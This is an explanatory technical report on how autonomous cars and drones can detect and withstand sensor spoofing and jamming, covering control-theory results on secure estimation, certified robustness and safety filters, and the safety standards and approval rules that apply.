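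Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The matrix C describes what each sensor measures, y is the list of readings, and e is the error the attacker adds to them. The error can be any size, but it affects the same q sensors throughout. Known inputs such as steering commands don't change the result.

The software can recover the state after T steps if and only if, for every nonzero z,

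the number of sensors with a nonzero reading in Cz, CAz, …, CA^(T−1)z is more than 2q

The vector z is the difference between two possible states, so the condition means that any two states must produce different measurements on more than 2q sensors. If only 2q sensors' measurements differed, an attacker could falsify q of them and make both states fit the data equally well. This is the earlier voting argument applied to whole paths instead of single readings.

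It follows that the number of correctable sensors is always less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost every choice of A and C reaches the maximum, which is two false sensors out of five. Vehicles, however, can easily be among the exceptions. Take a car with two sensors that measure distance to a wall and three that measure speed. If two possible positions differ by 10 metres but the speed is the same, the three speed sensors give identical readings for both. Only two sensors can distinguish the positions, and two is not more than 2q even for q = 1. Five sensors therefore can't correct one false distance. (They can correct a false speed, because a wrong speed soon shows up in the distances too.)

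On a small drone, only the satellite receiver measures absolute position, because accelerometers and gyroscopes give the same readings wherever the drone is. Adding more inertial sensors therefore wouldn't help it correct a spoofed position. A driverless car can also match camera and lidar data to its map, so it may have the three comparable sources it needs, although both matches could fail together if the map is wrong.

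To find the true state, the software looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain all the readings. This search can take a long time for a large system, but a vehicle with ten position sensors has only 1,024 possible sets to check. Fawzi and colleagues give a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of their number. For one set of readings from three equally good distance sensors, this means taking the median. The faster method can fail in some systems where checking every set would succeed.

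They also show that, in their model, a controller can stabilise the vehicle under attack only if the software could recover the vehicle's state, so a better controller can't make up for too few sensors.

The assumptions fit the vehicle's own motion better than its surroundings. The software can predict roughly how the vehicle will respond to the brakes, but not when the car ahead will brake, so a sudden change in measured distance might come from an attack or from real braking. The basic theorem also assumes no sensor noise. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers noisy sensors and shows that the software can then at best recover the state to within some error.

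### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Some attacks leave no evidence in the readings. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines an attack as undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. In a linear model like the one above, an attack on sensors alone can be undetectable only if it copies a natural motion of the system that no uncompromised sensor would respond to.

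A constant false offset in a drone's satellite position meets this definition. If the offset is 30 metres from the moment the receiver starts, every reading matches a normal flight 30 metres away, so no analysis of the satellite and inertial data can reveal it. An attack that begins in mid-flight leaves a trace, because the reported position moves without a matching change in the accelerometer readings. Perfect sensors would reveal even a slow drift, but the noise in real sensors can mask it and let it pass the innovation test.

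Pasqualetti and colleagues also link detecting an attack to identifying the false sensors. Some attack on k sensors is unidentifiable if and only if some attack on at most 2k sensors is undetectable. For sensors that all measure the same distance, an undetectable attack has to falsify every one of them, which gives these worst cases:

| Comparable sensors | One is false | Two are false |
|---|---|---|
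| 1 | Undetectable | – |
| 2 | Detectable, but not identifiable | Undetectable |
| 3 | Identifiable | Detectable, but not identifiable |
| 5 | Identifiable | Identifiable |

If two of three sensors are false, a majority vote could choose a false value, which is worse than reaching no decision. A vehicle that can't rule out two false sensors should therefore respond cautiously to any conflict among the three, even when two of them agree.

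Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that weaving slightly and checking whether the sensors respond doesn't help a vehicle detect the strongest attacker. In a linear system, the response to the weave adds to the false signal, so the attacker can use the same false signal without knowing about the weave. Such probing does catch weaker attacks, like replaying old recordings.

A radar's random chirps can still be useful despite this result. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the system completely and can add exactly the error they want to the final measurement, and random chirps make that error harder to create. The theorem's examples are also power grids and a water network, whose sensors don't emit signals of their own.

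Cameras and neural networks don't fit a linear model, so *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) extends the analysis to vehicles that steer with them. It gives conditions under which an attack can push the vehicle out of its safe region while almost certainly evading every possible detector. The attacker feeds the controller readings that resemble normal operation while the vehicle moves away from its intended path.

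The method works best on a system that is unstable without control. Suppose an uncorrected deviation doubles every second. The attacker lets a deviation of 1 centimetre grow and subtracts it from every reading that would reveal it. After 10 seconds the real deviation is more than 10 metres, but the controller still receives normal-looking data. A controller that settles faster makes a nonlinear system more vulnerable, because the false readings settle into a normal pattern sooner.

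An attacker using radio would struggle to do this to a drone. A multirotor's tilt is unstable in this way, but the drone calculates its tilt from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which don't use radio. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may need to falsify other sensors as well as the camera. They also assume that the attacker knows how the vehicle moves without control. The result is more worrying if an attacker has already entered a computer or network that carries all of a vehicle's sensor data.

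### How much jamming a control loop can withstand

When measurements go missing, the vehicle's error may grow until the next one arrives. Take a single error that grows at a rate of 0.5 per second when the controller is disconnected, and shrinks at a rate of 2 per second when it is connected. If p is the share of time without a connection, the error shrinks in the long run when

0.5 p < 2 (1 − p)

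which gives p < 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Outages must therefore average less than 80 per cent of the time.

*Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) proves a limit of this form for linear systems with many variables. The result doesn't assume that outages are random or follow a pattern, so it covers a jammer that chooses the worst moments. It limits only the total outage time, which can be at most κ + t/τ after t seconds. The constant κ allows for a long outage at any one time, and 1/τ is the maximum long-run share of time lost to outages.

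A vehicle can be stable in this sense and still be unsafe. In the example, a single 10-second outage multiplies the error by about 148, so an error of 10 centimetres grows to about 15 metres. The theorem guarantees only that the error will shrink again afterwards, and a car or drone may have hit something by then.

The first theorem also assumes that the controller can reconnect the instant the jamming stops. Real systems send messages at intervals. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, restate the later condition by De Persis and Tesi that allows for this:

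1/T + Δ/τ_D < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

Here 1/T is the long-run share of time with jamming, τ_D is the average time between the starts of consecutive outages, and Δ is the time between messages. The right-hand side depends on how fast the error shrinks while there is a connection (ω₁) and how fast it grows while there isn't (ω₂).

The term Δ/τ_D accounts for the wait after each outage. When jamming stops, the next message may still be up to Δ seconds away, so many short outages do more damage than one long outage of the same total length. If a drone sends its position every 0.1 seconds, a jammer that hits each message with a 0.01-second pulse blocks them all while transmitting only 10 per cent of the time. Here Δ/τ_D equals 1, and the condition correctly fails.

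For the same single-error example, the published formulas for ω₁ and ω₂ give a much stricter limit of about 17 per cent, compared with 80 per cent from the simple calculation. Part of the difference comes from cautious approximations in the proof. The rest arises because the theorem assumes that the vehicle keeps applying the last command it received, which can make the error worse. If the error was 1 metre when contact was lost, the held command corrects it within half a second and then overshoots. After 2 seconds the error is 5.9 metres in the opposite direction. With no command, it would have been 2.7 metres.

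### Predicting through an outage

A controller that predicts the missing measurements can tolerate more jamming. Feng and Tesi put the controller on the vehicle, beside its motors or brakes, and give it a model of how the vehicle moves. When measurements stop, the controller acts on the model's prediction, and each new measurement resets it. The limit then rises to

1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1

No controller can do better in general, because at a value of 1 a well-timed jammer can block every message.

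Below that limit, the proof also gives the longest possible gap between successful messages:

(κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D) + Δ

where η allows for a burst of extra outages. With a message every 0.1 seconds, κ = 1 second, η = 1, an outage every second on average and jamming half the time, the gap is at most 2.85 seconds. If the jammer is active 80 per cent of the time, it can reach 11.1 seconds. The system is stable in both cases, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 79 metres in the first gap and 308 in the second.

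If the controller is not on the vehicle, it can send future commands for the vehicle to store. Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, calculate how many commands the vehicle needs. In the single-error example, covering the 2.85-second gap takes about 2.4 seconds of stored commands. As the vehicle stores more commands, the limit approaches that of an on-board controller.

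These results suit a drone whose satellite signal is intermittent. The controller is on board, jamming interrupts the satellite position measurements, and inertial navigation provides the prediction. The theorem then allows jamming for any average share of the time below 100 per cent, but the position error during each gap depends on the inertial sensors. With the accelerometer error used earlier, the position error would be 18 metres after a minute.

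The theorems matter little for a driverless car that only receives advice over its mobile link, because the link isn't part of the steering or braking loop. They are more relevant to remote driving and to convoys, where messages directly affect a vehicle's speed, but the guarantee still requires known limits on the jammer. A transmitter with a steady power supply can run all the time, in which case 1/T equals 1 and no limit holds. This is why a convoy needs the fallback that widens the gaps between vehicles.

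The controller also needs a good model of the vehicle. *Data-driven control of network systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use recorded data instead of a model, including one design that reaches the maximum resilience to jamming. These methods typically find a controller that works for every system consistent with the recordings, which requires a known limit on the noise in the recordings.

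### Certified robustness for several sensors

The theorems so far treat each sensor as a source of a few numbers, but a neural network takes in thousands of pixels and points. Tests of a network's robustness, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, cover only the attacks that the testers chose. *Certified robustness* is a proof that a network's output for a particular input stays the same under every change within a stated limit.

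Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first such method for networks that combine several kinds of data. The attacker may know everything about the network and change all the sensors' data at once, but can add, delete or modify only a limited number of elements, such as pixels or points, in each sensor's data. The attacker can change each of those elements by any amount.

MMCert runs the network many times, each time on a small random sample of every sensor's data, and takes the most common answer. If the attacker has changed only a few elements, most samples contain none of them, so the vote can't change much. For points added to one sensor, leaving out small rounding terms, the answer is certain to stay the same if

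p_A − p_B ≥ (1 − R) / R

Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the most common answer and the runner-up, and R is the probability that a random sample contains none of the added points.

Suppose a radar frame has 300 points, each sample contains 10 of them, and the question is whether there is a car ahead. If an attacker adds 8 points, R is about 0.77, so the winning answer needs a lead of 31 percentage points. A vote of 66 to 34 would be enough, whatever the 8 points look like. If the attacker also modifies 10 pixels in a 100,000-pixel image, and each sample contains 500 of the image's pixels, the required lead rises to about 40 percentage points.

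The guarantee depends on discarding most of the data. With samples of 100 radar points instead of 10, R falls to about 0.04 and no lead is large enough for a guarantee. But a network that receives only one radar point in thirty will be less accurate even without an attack. The repeated runs also take a lot of computation. A system using 1,000 samples per frame at 20 frames a second would have to run the network 20,000 times a second. Because a finite number of runs only estimates the vote, the certificate holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

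Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on emotion recognition and on road segmentation, which labels each pixel as road or not. The road test combined camera images with depth images, which in a car would come from lidar. Neither test used radar. The team measured *certified pixel accuracy*, the share of pixels whose label is correct and provably can't change within the limit. At 80 per cent, for example, the attacker could make at most 20 per cent of the labels wrong. MMCert gave stronger guarantees than an existing single-sensor method that the team had extended to several sensors.

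### Why the limit may not match a radar attack

Counting changed elements makes sense for edits to an image file, where each extra pixel makes the change more visible. A radar attacker doesn't need separate effort for each point, since one transmitter can add a compact false car, raise the detection threshold around a real one, or flood the whole frame. The number of changed points depends as much on the radar's processing as on the attacker's effort. An 8-point false car falls within the example's limit, but broad jamming, which could change all 300 points, exceeds it.

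Certification is harder when a network combines several frames, as many do, because a spoofer can add the same false car to each one. Over five frames, 8 false points in each add up to 40 out of about 1,500. Even if each sample still contains only one in thirty of the points, R falls to about 0.26, and no certificate is possible.

Some other certificates allow every element to change, but only by a limited amount. That suits faint noise, but a spoofer can move an object by 10 metres. Khazraei and colleagues also object to research on small changes for this reason, since an attacker who controls a sensor has no reason to keep the error small.

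A more basic problem is that if adding any 8 radar points provably can't change a network's answer, then 8 points from a real car can't change it either. On a clear day this may not matter, because a real car also changes thousands of camera pixels, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. But in fog the car might appear only on radar, and the network would then be guaranteed to give the same answer as if the car weren't there.

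### Safety filters and reachable sets

A *runtime safety filter* checks each driving command before the car carries it out, and replaces any that could lead to a state from which the car can no longer avoid a collision. It does not prove that the perception network is right. The filter computes a *reachable set*, which contains every position and speed the car could have after the next step, given the limits on measurement error and on what other road users might do. The command is safe if the car could still stop in time from every state in the set.

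Take a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a stationary object. With the earlier reaction time and braking, it needs 19 metres to stop, and it covers another 1.4 metres before a filter that runs ten times a second checks again. If the distance measurement can be wrong by at most ε, the filter allows the car to keep its speed only while

measured distance − ε ≥ 20.4 metres

With ε = 1 metre, the filter brakes when the measured distance falls to 21.4 metres. The car then stops in time regardless of what the driving software commands, as long as the brakes work as expected.

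If a spoofer adds 10 metres to the measurement, the object is only 11.4 metres away when the filter brakes, and the car hits it at about 40 kilometres per hour. The proof is correct, but it assumes a measurement error of at most 1 metre. Raising ε to 11 metres would cover this attack, but the car would have to keep an extra 10 metres from everything on every trip, and it still wouldn't be protected against an attack that added 20 metres.

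The limit on sensing error usually comes from tests under normal conditions. Khazraei and colleagues assume such a limit only for perception that isn't under attack, and only near conditions that the training data covers well. They put no limit on the attacker's data. Waymo's trajectory-checking layer would presumably need a valid error limit too.

Sensor voting can supply a minimum distance that holds under attack. If the filter uses the lower end of Marzullo's interval as the distance, and at most one of the three sensors gives a false reading, the true distance can't be smaller. In the first example the filter would use 49.5 metres, and a false radar reading could lower that to 45 but no further. With radar and camera alone, the filter would have to use 18 metres and brake at once. The attacker could then force an unnecessary stop but couldn't cause a collision with the object ahead.

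This combination doesn't cover an object that every sensor misses, because there is no interval to use. To avoid this gap, the filter would have to treat any area the sensors can't check as occupied. Neither the combination nor the error graphs by Zhang and colleagues prove that the rest of the software is safe, and the graphs are not meant for formal verification.

Reachable sets handle jamming better than spoofing, because the software can detect a missing signal and enlarge the set. Suppose a drone loses its satellite position while hovering 50 metres from a building, and its accelerometer error is at most 0.01 metres per second squared. If this is the only source of error, the set of its possible positions reaches the building after 100 seconds, so the filter has that long to land the drone or find another source of position. If a spoofer supplies a false position, the set stays small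 but is in the wrong place, and the filter would not intervene.

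## Safety standards and approval tests

Proofs about spoofing and jamming assume a limit on what the attacker can do, but approval rules rarely specify such a limit. Most of these rules require a manufacturer or operator to assess the risks and justify its own defences. The main cybersecurity rule for cars does not specifically require tests with a spoofed radar, jammed satellite signals or a failed network. New UN rules for automated cars and US rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight were not yet in force in early December 2026.

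### Regulation 155 and the threats it lists

The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts international talks on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity conditions for new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a process for managing cyber risks. It must then assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing", though the regulation doesn't define how much is sufficient.

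An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider, with a mitigation for each.

| Threat in the annex | Listed mitigation | Fit with signal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite or vehicle-to-vehicle messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Stops forged messages, but not delayed copies of real satellite signals |
| Denial of service, including blocked messages between vehicles | Detect the attack and recover | A jammed link may not recover until the jamming stops |
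| Attack on the company's servers | Security controls and recovery measures | Covers one possible cause of a fleet-wide stoppage |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access | Poor for radar, which has no login to protect |

The annex doesn't mention radar by name. A manufacturer could treat radar spoofing as sensor interference, but would then need a more suitable mitigation than the listed one, as the regulation requires whenever a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient. For falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which could also help against radar spoofing.

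The approval authority must also test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It checks a sample of the security measures, mainly those for risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. If the manufacturer rates radar spoofing as a low risk, the authority may never test for it. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database, so some countries may have a pass mark even though the regulation doesn't contain one.

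It is hard to write a particular defence into a rule, as the case of satellite spoofing shows. In January 2023, an expert from the engineering body SAE International objected to the annex's treatment of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. He agreed cryptographic authentication might be a good defence, but didn't want it listed before it was widely used in production vehicles. The 2025 text still lists false satellite messages and the duty to verify them. A car could now meet this duty with Galileo's authentication and still accept a replayed signal. In April 2026, the UK proposed changes to the annex's entries on spoofing and denial of service (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026)).

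The regulation also requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attempted attacks. For this data to be useful in investigating attacks on radar, a manufacturer would probably have to store some of the raw radar data as well as the list of detected objects.

### Attacks and ordinary sensor limits

Manufacturers use separate engineering standards for different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, as when a radar mistakes a metal bridge for a stopped car. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. UNECE lists all three as examples of standards an approval authority's staff should know.

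ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to identify possible attacks, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide which risks to reduce, but it sets no fixed attack test. Engineers can rate feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker needs. These ratings can quickly go out of date, for example when attackers find a way to estimate a radar's unknown chirps by listening to them.

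ISO 21448 also requires a process in which engineers test known hazardous conditions and search for unknown ones. The manufacturer sets and justifies its own target for the remaining risk. The standard does not cover cyberattacks.

A false object on a car's radar falls under ISO 21448 if another car's radar creates it accidentally, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker creates it on purpose. A manufacturer that studied only accidental interference would mostly see brief, scattered false objects, and could miss how its software responds to a steady false car.

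### Rules for automated driving

A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules are split into two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others don't.

Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't enter into force before late January 2027.

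The matching global technical regulation has no direct force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each participating country starts its own process to adopt some or all of it, or explains in writing why it can't. (NHTSA is the US vehicle-safety regulator.)

Under both texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Neither text defines this level of safety with a number. The manufacturer submits a *safety case*, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence, and an authority or assessor reviews it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than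 on strict test methods.

The draft global regulation lets countries run confirmatory tests. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, complains that the draft doesn't precisely define the test scenarios. A country could presumably choose to test how a vehicle handles a spoofed radar or a lost connection.

A guidance document may add more detail, and the forum expects to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The draft covers normal, critical and failure situations (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). Spoofing doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because the radar hasn't failed and the traffic may be normal. China plans national rules that are more detailed than the global text (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated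 vehicles since 2022 (the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022)).

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which must be objective and measurable. No known federal standard tests a car against spoofing or jamming. The closest is probably a test in NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, in which a car approaches a steel plate lying on the road and must not brake hard. The plate produces a real radar echo, so the test doesn't show how the car would respond to a forged one.

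### Tests with strong radio fields

Cars in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 10 undergo an interference test. A laboratory exposes the vehicle to strong radio fields and checks that functions such as steering and braking keep working. This shows that the fields don't disrupt the wiring or electronics.

The electromagnetic immunity test for cars is a poor guide to how a car would respond to jamming or spoofing. It covers frequencies only up to a few gigahertz, far below those of car radars. It also uses a field of about 30 volts per metre, while a false satellite navigation signal can be trillions of times weaker in power. A car could pass the test and still accept the false signal, because its receiver would be working as designed.

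### Drone flights beyond the operator's sight

US drone operators currently need individual permission for most flights beyond their sight. A proposed rule called Part 108 would make such flights routine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had until December 7, 2026, to issue the final version, but the rule was still under government review on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

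The FAA and TSA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), is largely performance-based. Operators would have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure good communications coverage, particularly to deal with lost links (Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). They would also have to report cybersecurity incidents to the FAA. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* notes that the cybersecurity rules set goals without prescribing controls, and warns that this leaves "risky room for interpretation". It is not yet known whether the final rule will require a test with a jammed link or a false satellite position.

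The proposal could also make jamming more dangerous, because crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. If someone jammed a drone's receiver, the drone might miss an aircraft's broadcast and treat that aircraft as one that had to give way. Ryan reports that US government auditors found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

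In the EU, most drone flights beyond the operator's sight need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, under Regulation 2019/947. The usual assessment method, SORA, requires evidence that the control link and outside services such as satellite navigation suit the flight. It also requires that no "probable" failure takes the drone outside its approved area. SORA sets the required levels of safety and evidence but does not specify a standard test for jamming or spoofing.

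| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Test with forged or lost signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Process | None named; authorities choose what to sample |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published in 2021 | Process | No fixed test |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Process, with targets set by the manufacturer | Attacks are out of scope |
| UN automated-driving rules | Approved; Regulation 185 not yet in force | Process and a general performance level | Optional tests, with scenarios not precisely defined in the draft |
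| US federal car standards | In force | Measurable performance, often in specific tests | None known |
| US Part 108 | Proposed | Performance goals | Unknown until the final text |
| EU drone rules | In force | Risk assessment and performance levels | No standard test |

### Random faults and chosen moments

A safety case that treats lost signals as random faults can badly underestimate the risk of an attack. Suppose a drone needs satellite navigation to land, which takes the last 20 seconds of a 30-minute flight, and one flight in 100 has a 10-second outage at a random time. One in 60 of these outages overlaps the landing, so the drone loses its position while landing on about one flight in 6,000. But an attacker beside the landing site can switch on a jammer whenever a drone arrives. The risk then depends on how often someone attacks, which can't be estimated from records of random outages.

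Backup sensors raise the same problem. If a radar and a camera each fail independently in 1 frame in 10,000, both fail together in 1 frame in 100 million. But an attacker can spoof the radar in every frame and wait for fog to weaken the camera. Good timing can also help an attacker spoof satellite navigation, as in the earlier example of a car leaving a tunnel.

A safety case should assume that an attack happens at the worst moment within stated limits, and show what the vehicle does next. Estimates of the probability of an attack may still help a company decide which defences to build first. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report new attacks to the authorities at least once a year, and these reports could eventually improve the estimates.

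### What a usable safety claim would contain

A claim that a car "resists radar spoofing" is too vague to test. A testable claim must include the attacker's abilities, the operating conditions, the detection time, the permitted false alarm rate and the fallback. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Spoofed car radar | Spoofed drone position | Lost robotaxi connection |
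|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One transmitter that can copy or reflect chirps but not affect the camera | One ground transmitter that shifts the position by up to 1 m/s | A jammer covering 1 km, or an attack on the company's servers |
| Conditions | Up to 80 km/h, with a camera range of at least 60 m | Daylight, over mapped land | Any road in the service area, with the whole fleet affected |
| Detection | Within 0.8 seconds | Before the error reaches 10 m | Within 5 seconds |
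| False alarms | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 flight hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Fallback | Slow down and drive by camera | Fly by camera to a landing place | Continue briefly, then pull over outside traffic lanes |

These numbers depend on one another. If an attacker hides a stationary car from the radar, the camera has to find it in time. Let D be the distance at which the camera can first detect it, v the speed, t the time needed to start braking once the software trusts the camera, and a the braking deceleration. The time available to recognise the attack is

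D / v − t − v / (2a)

With a camera range of 60 metres, a braking delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car has 0.8 seconds to recognise the attack at 80 kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, the available time is slightly below zero. The car would hit the obstacle even if it recognised the attack instantly, so the claim can't cover that speed.

For a drone, a limit on position error is more useful than a time limit. A false drift of 1 metre per second reaches 10 metres in 10 seconds, while a drift of 0.1 metres per second takes 100 seconds. The claim should also cover drifts too slow for the detector to pick up.

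The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would have 30 a day. That might be acceptable if each alarm only made a car slow down for a few seconds, but not if it stopped the car in a traffic lane. The test that Park and Yoo designed for drone swarms would raise about 700 false alarms in 1,000 flight hours, so it would need a much stricter setting before it could be used to trigger landings.

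A claim that a defence works also needs enough trials to support it. If the defence stops about 300 attacks in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it stops at least 99 per cent of attacks of that kind. An attacker can still change methods, as MadRadar did when it switched to a wider blur. Testers should therefore know how the defence works and have time to adapt their attack to it.

### Flexible rules and adversarial tests

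Regulators have practical reasons for leaving the method to manufacturers. A fixed radar test would be irrelevant to a car that uses only cameras, and could become obsolete as radars change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data and methods needed for automated-driving performance standards "do not yet exist". AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

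The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that detailed paperwork could slow software updates and that outside testers may lack the skill to assess such complex systems. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes, partly to avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update (GlobalAutoRegs).

Researchers argue for common tests because results are otherwise hard to compare. Sharifi and colleagues want standard test sites and measures that cover different jammers and operating conditions. Without them, a regulator has little basis for deciding whether one drone's anti-jamming defence is better than another's. Enforcement is also difficult because, according to Rout and Kumar, drones lack the hardware and software that authorities would need to enforce security rules.

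These positions are closer than they look. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver", and asks for objective, scenario-based measures with clear acceptance criteria. An attack test could provide such a measure. It would specify the attacker's abilities and the required outcome, and leave the manufacturer free to use random chirps, better sensor fusion or a lower speed.

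Manufacturers can tune a defence to pass a published test, so regulators could use the test as a minimum and add a period in which independent testers try to beat the defence. The alliance would rather have regulators audit manufacturers' own tests, which would cost less, but regulators would need to see the attacks that succeeded as well as those that failed. After a software update, the manufacturer could replay recorded attacks in simulation, and repeat the physical tests if the sensors had changed or the replay gave a different result.
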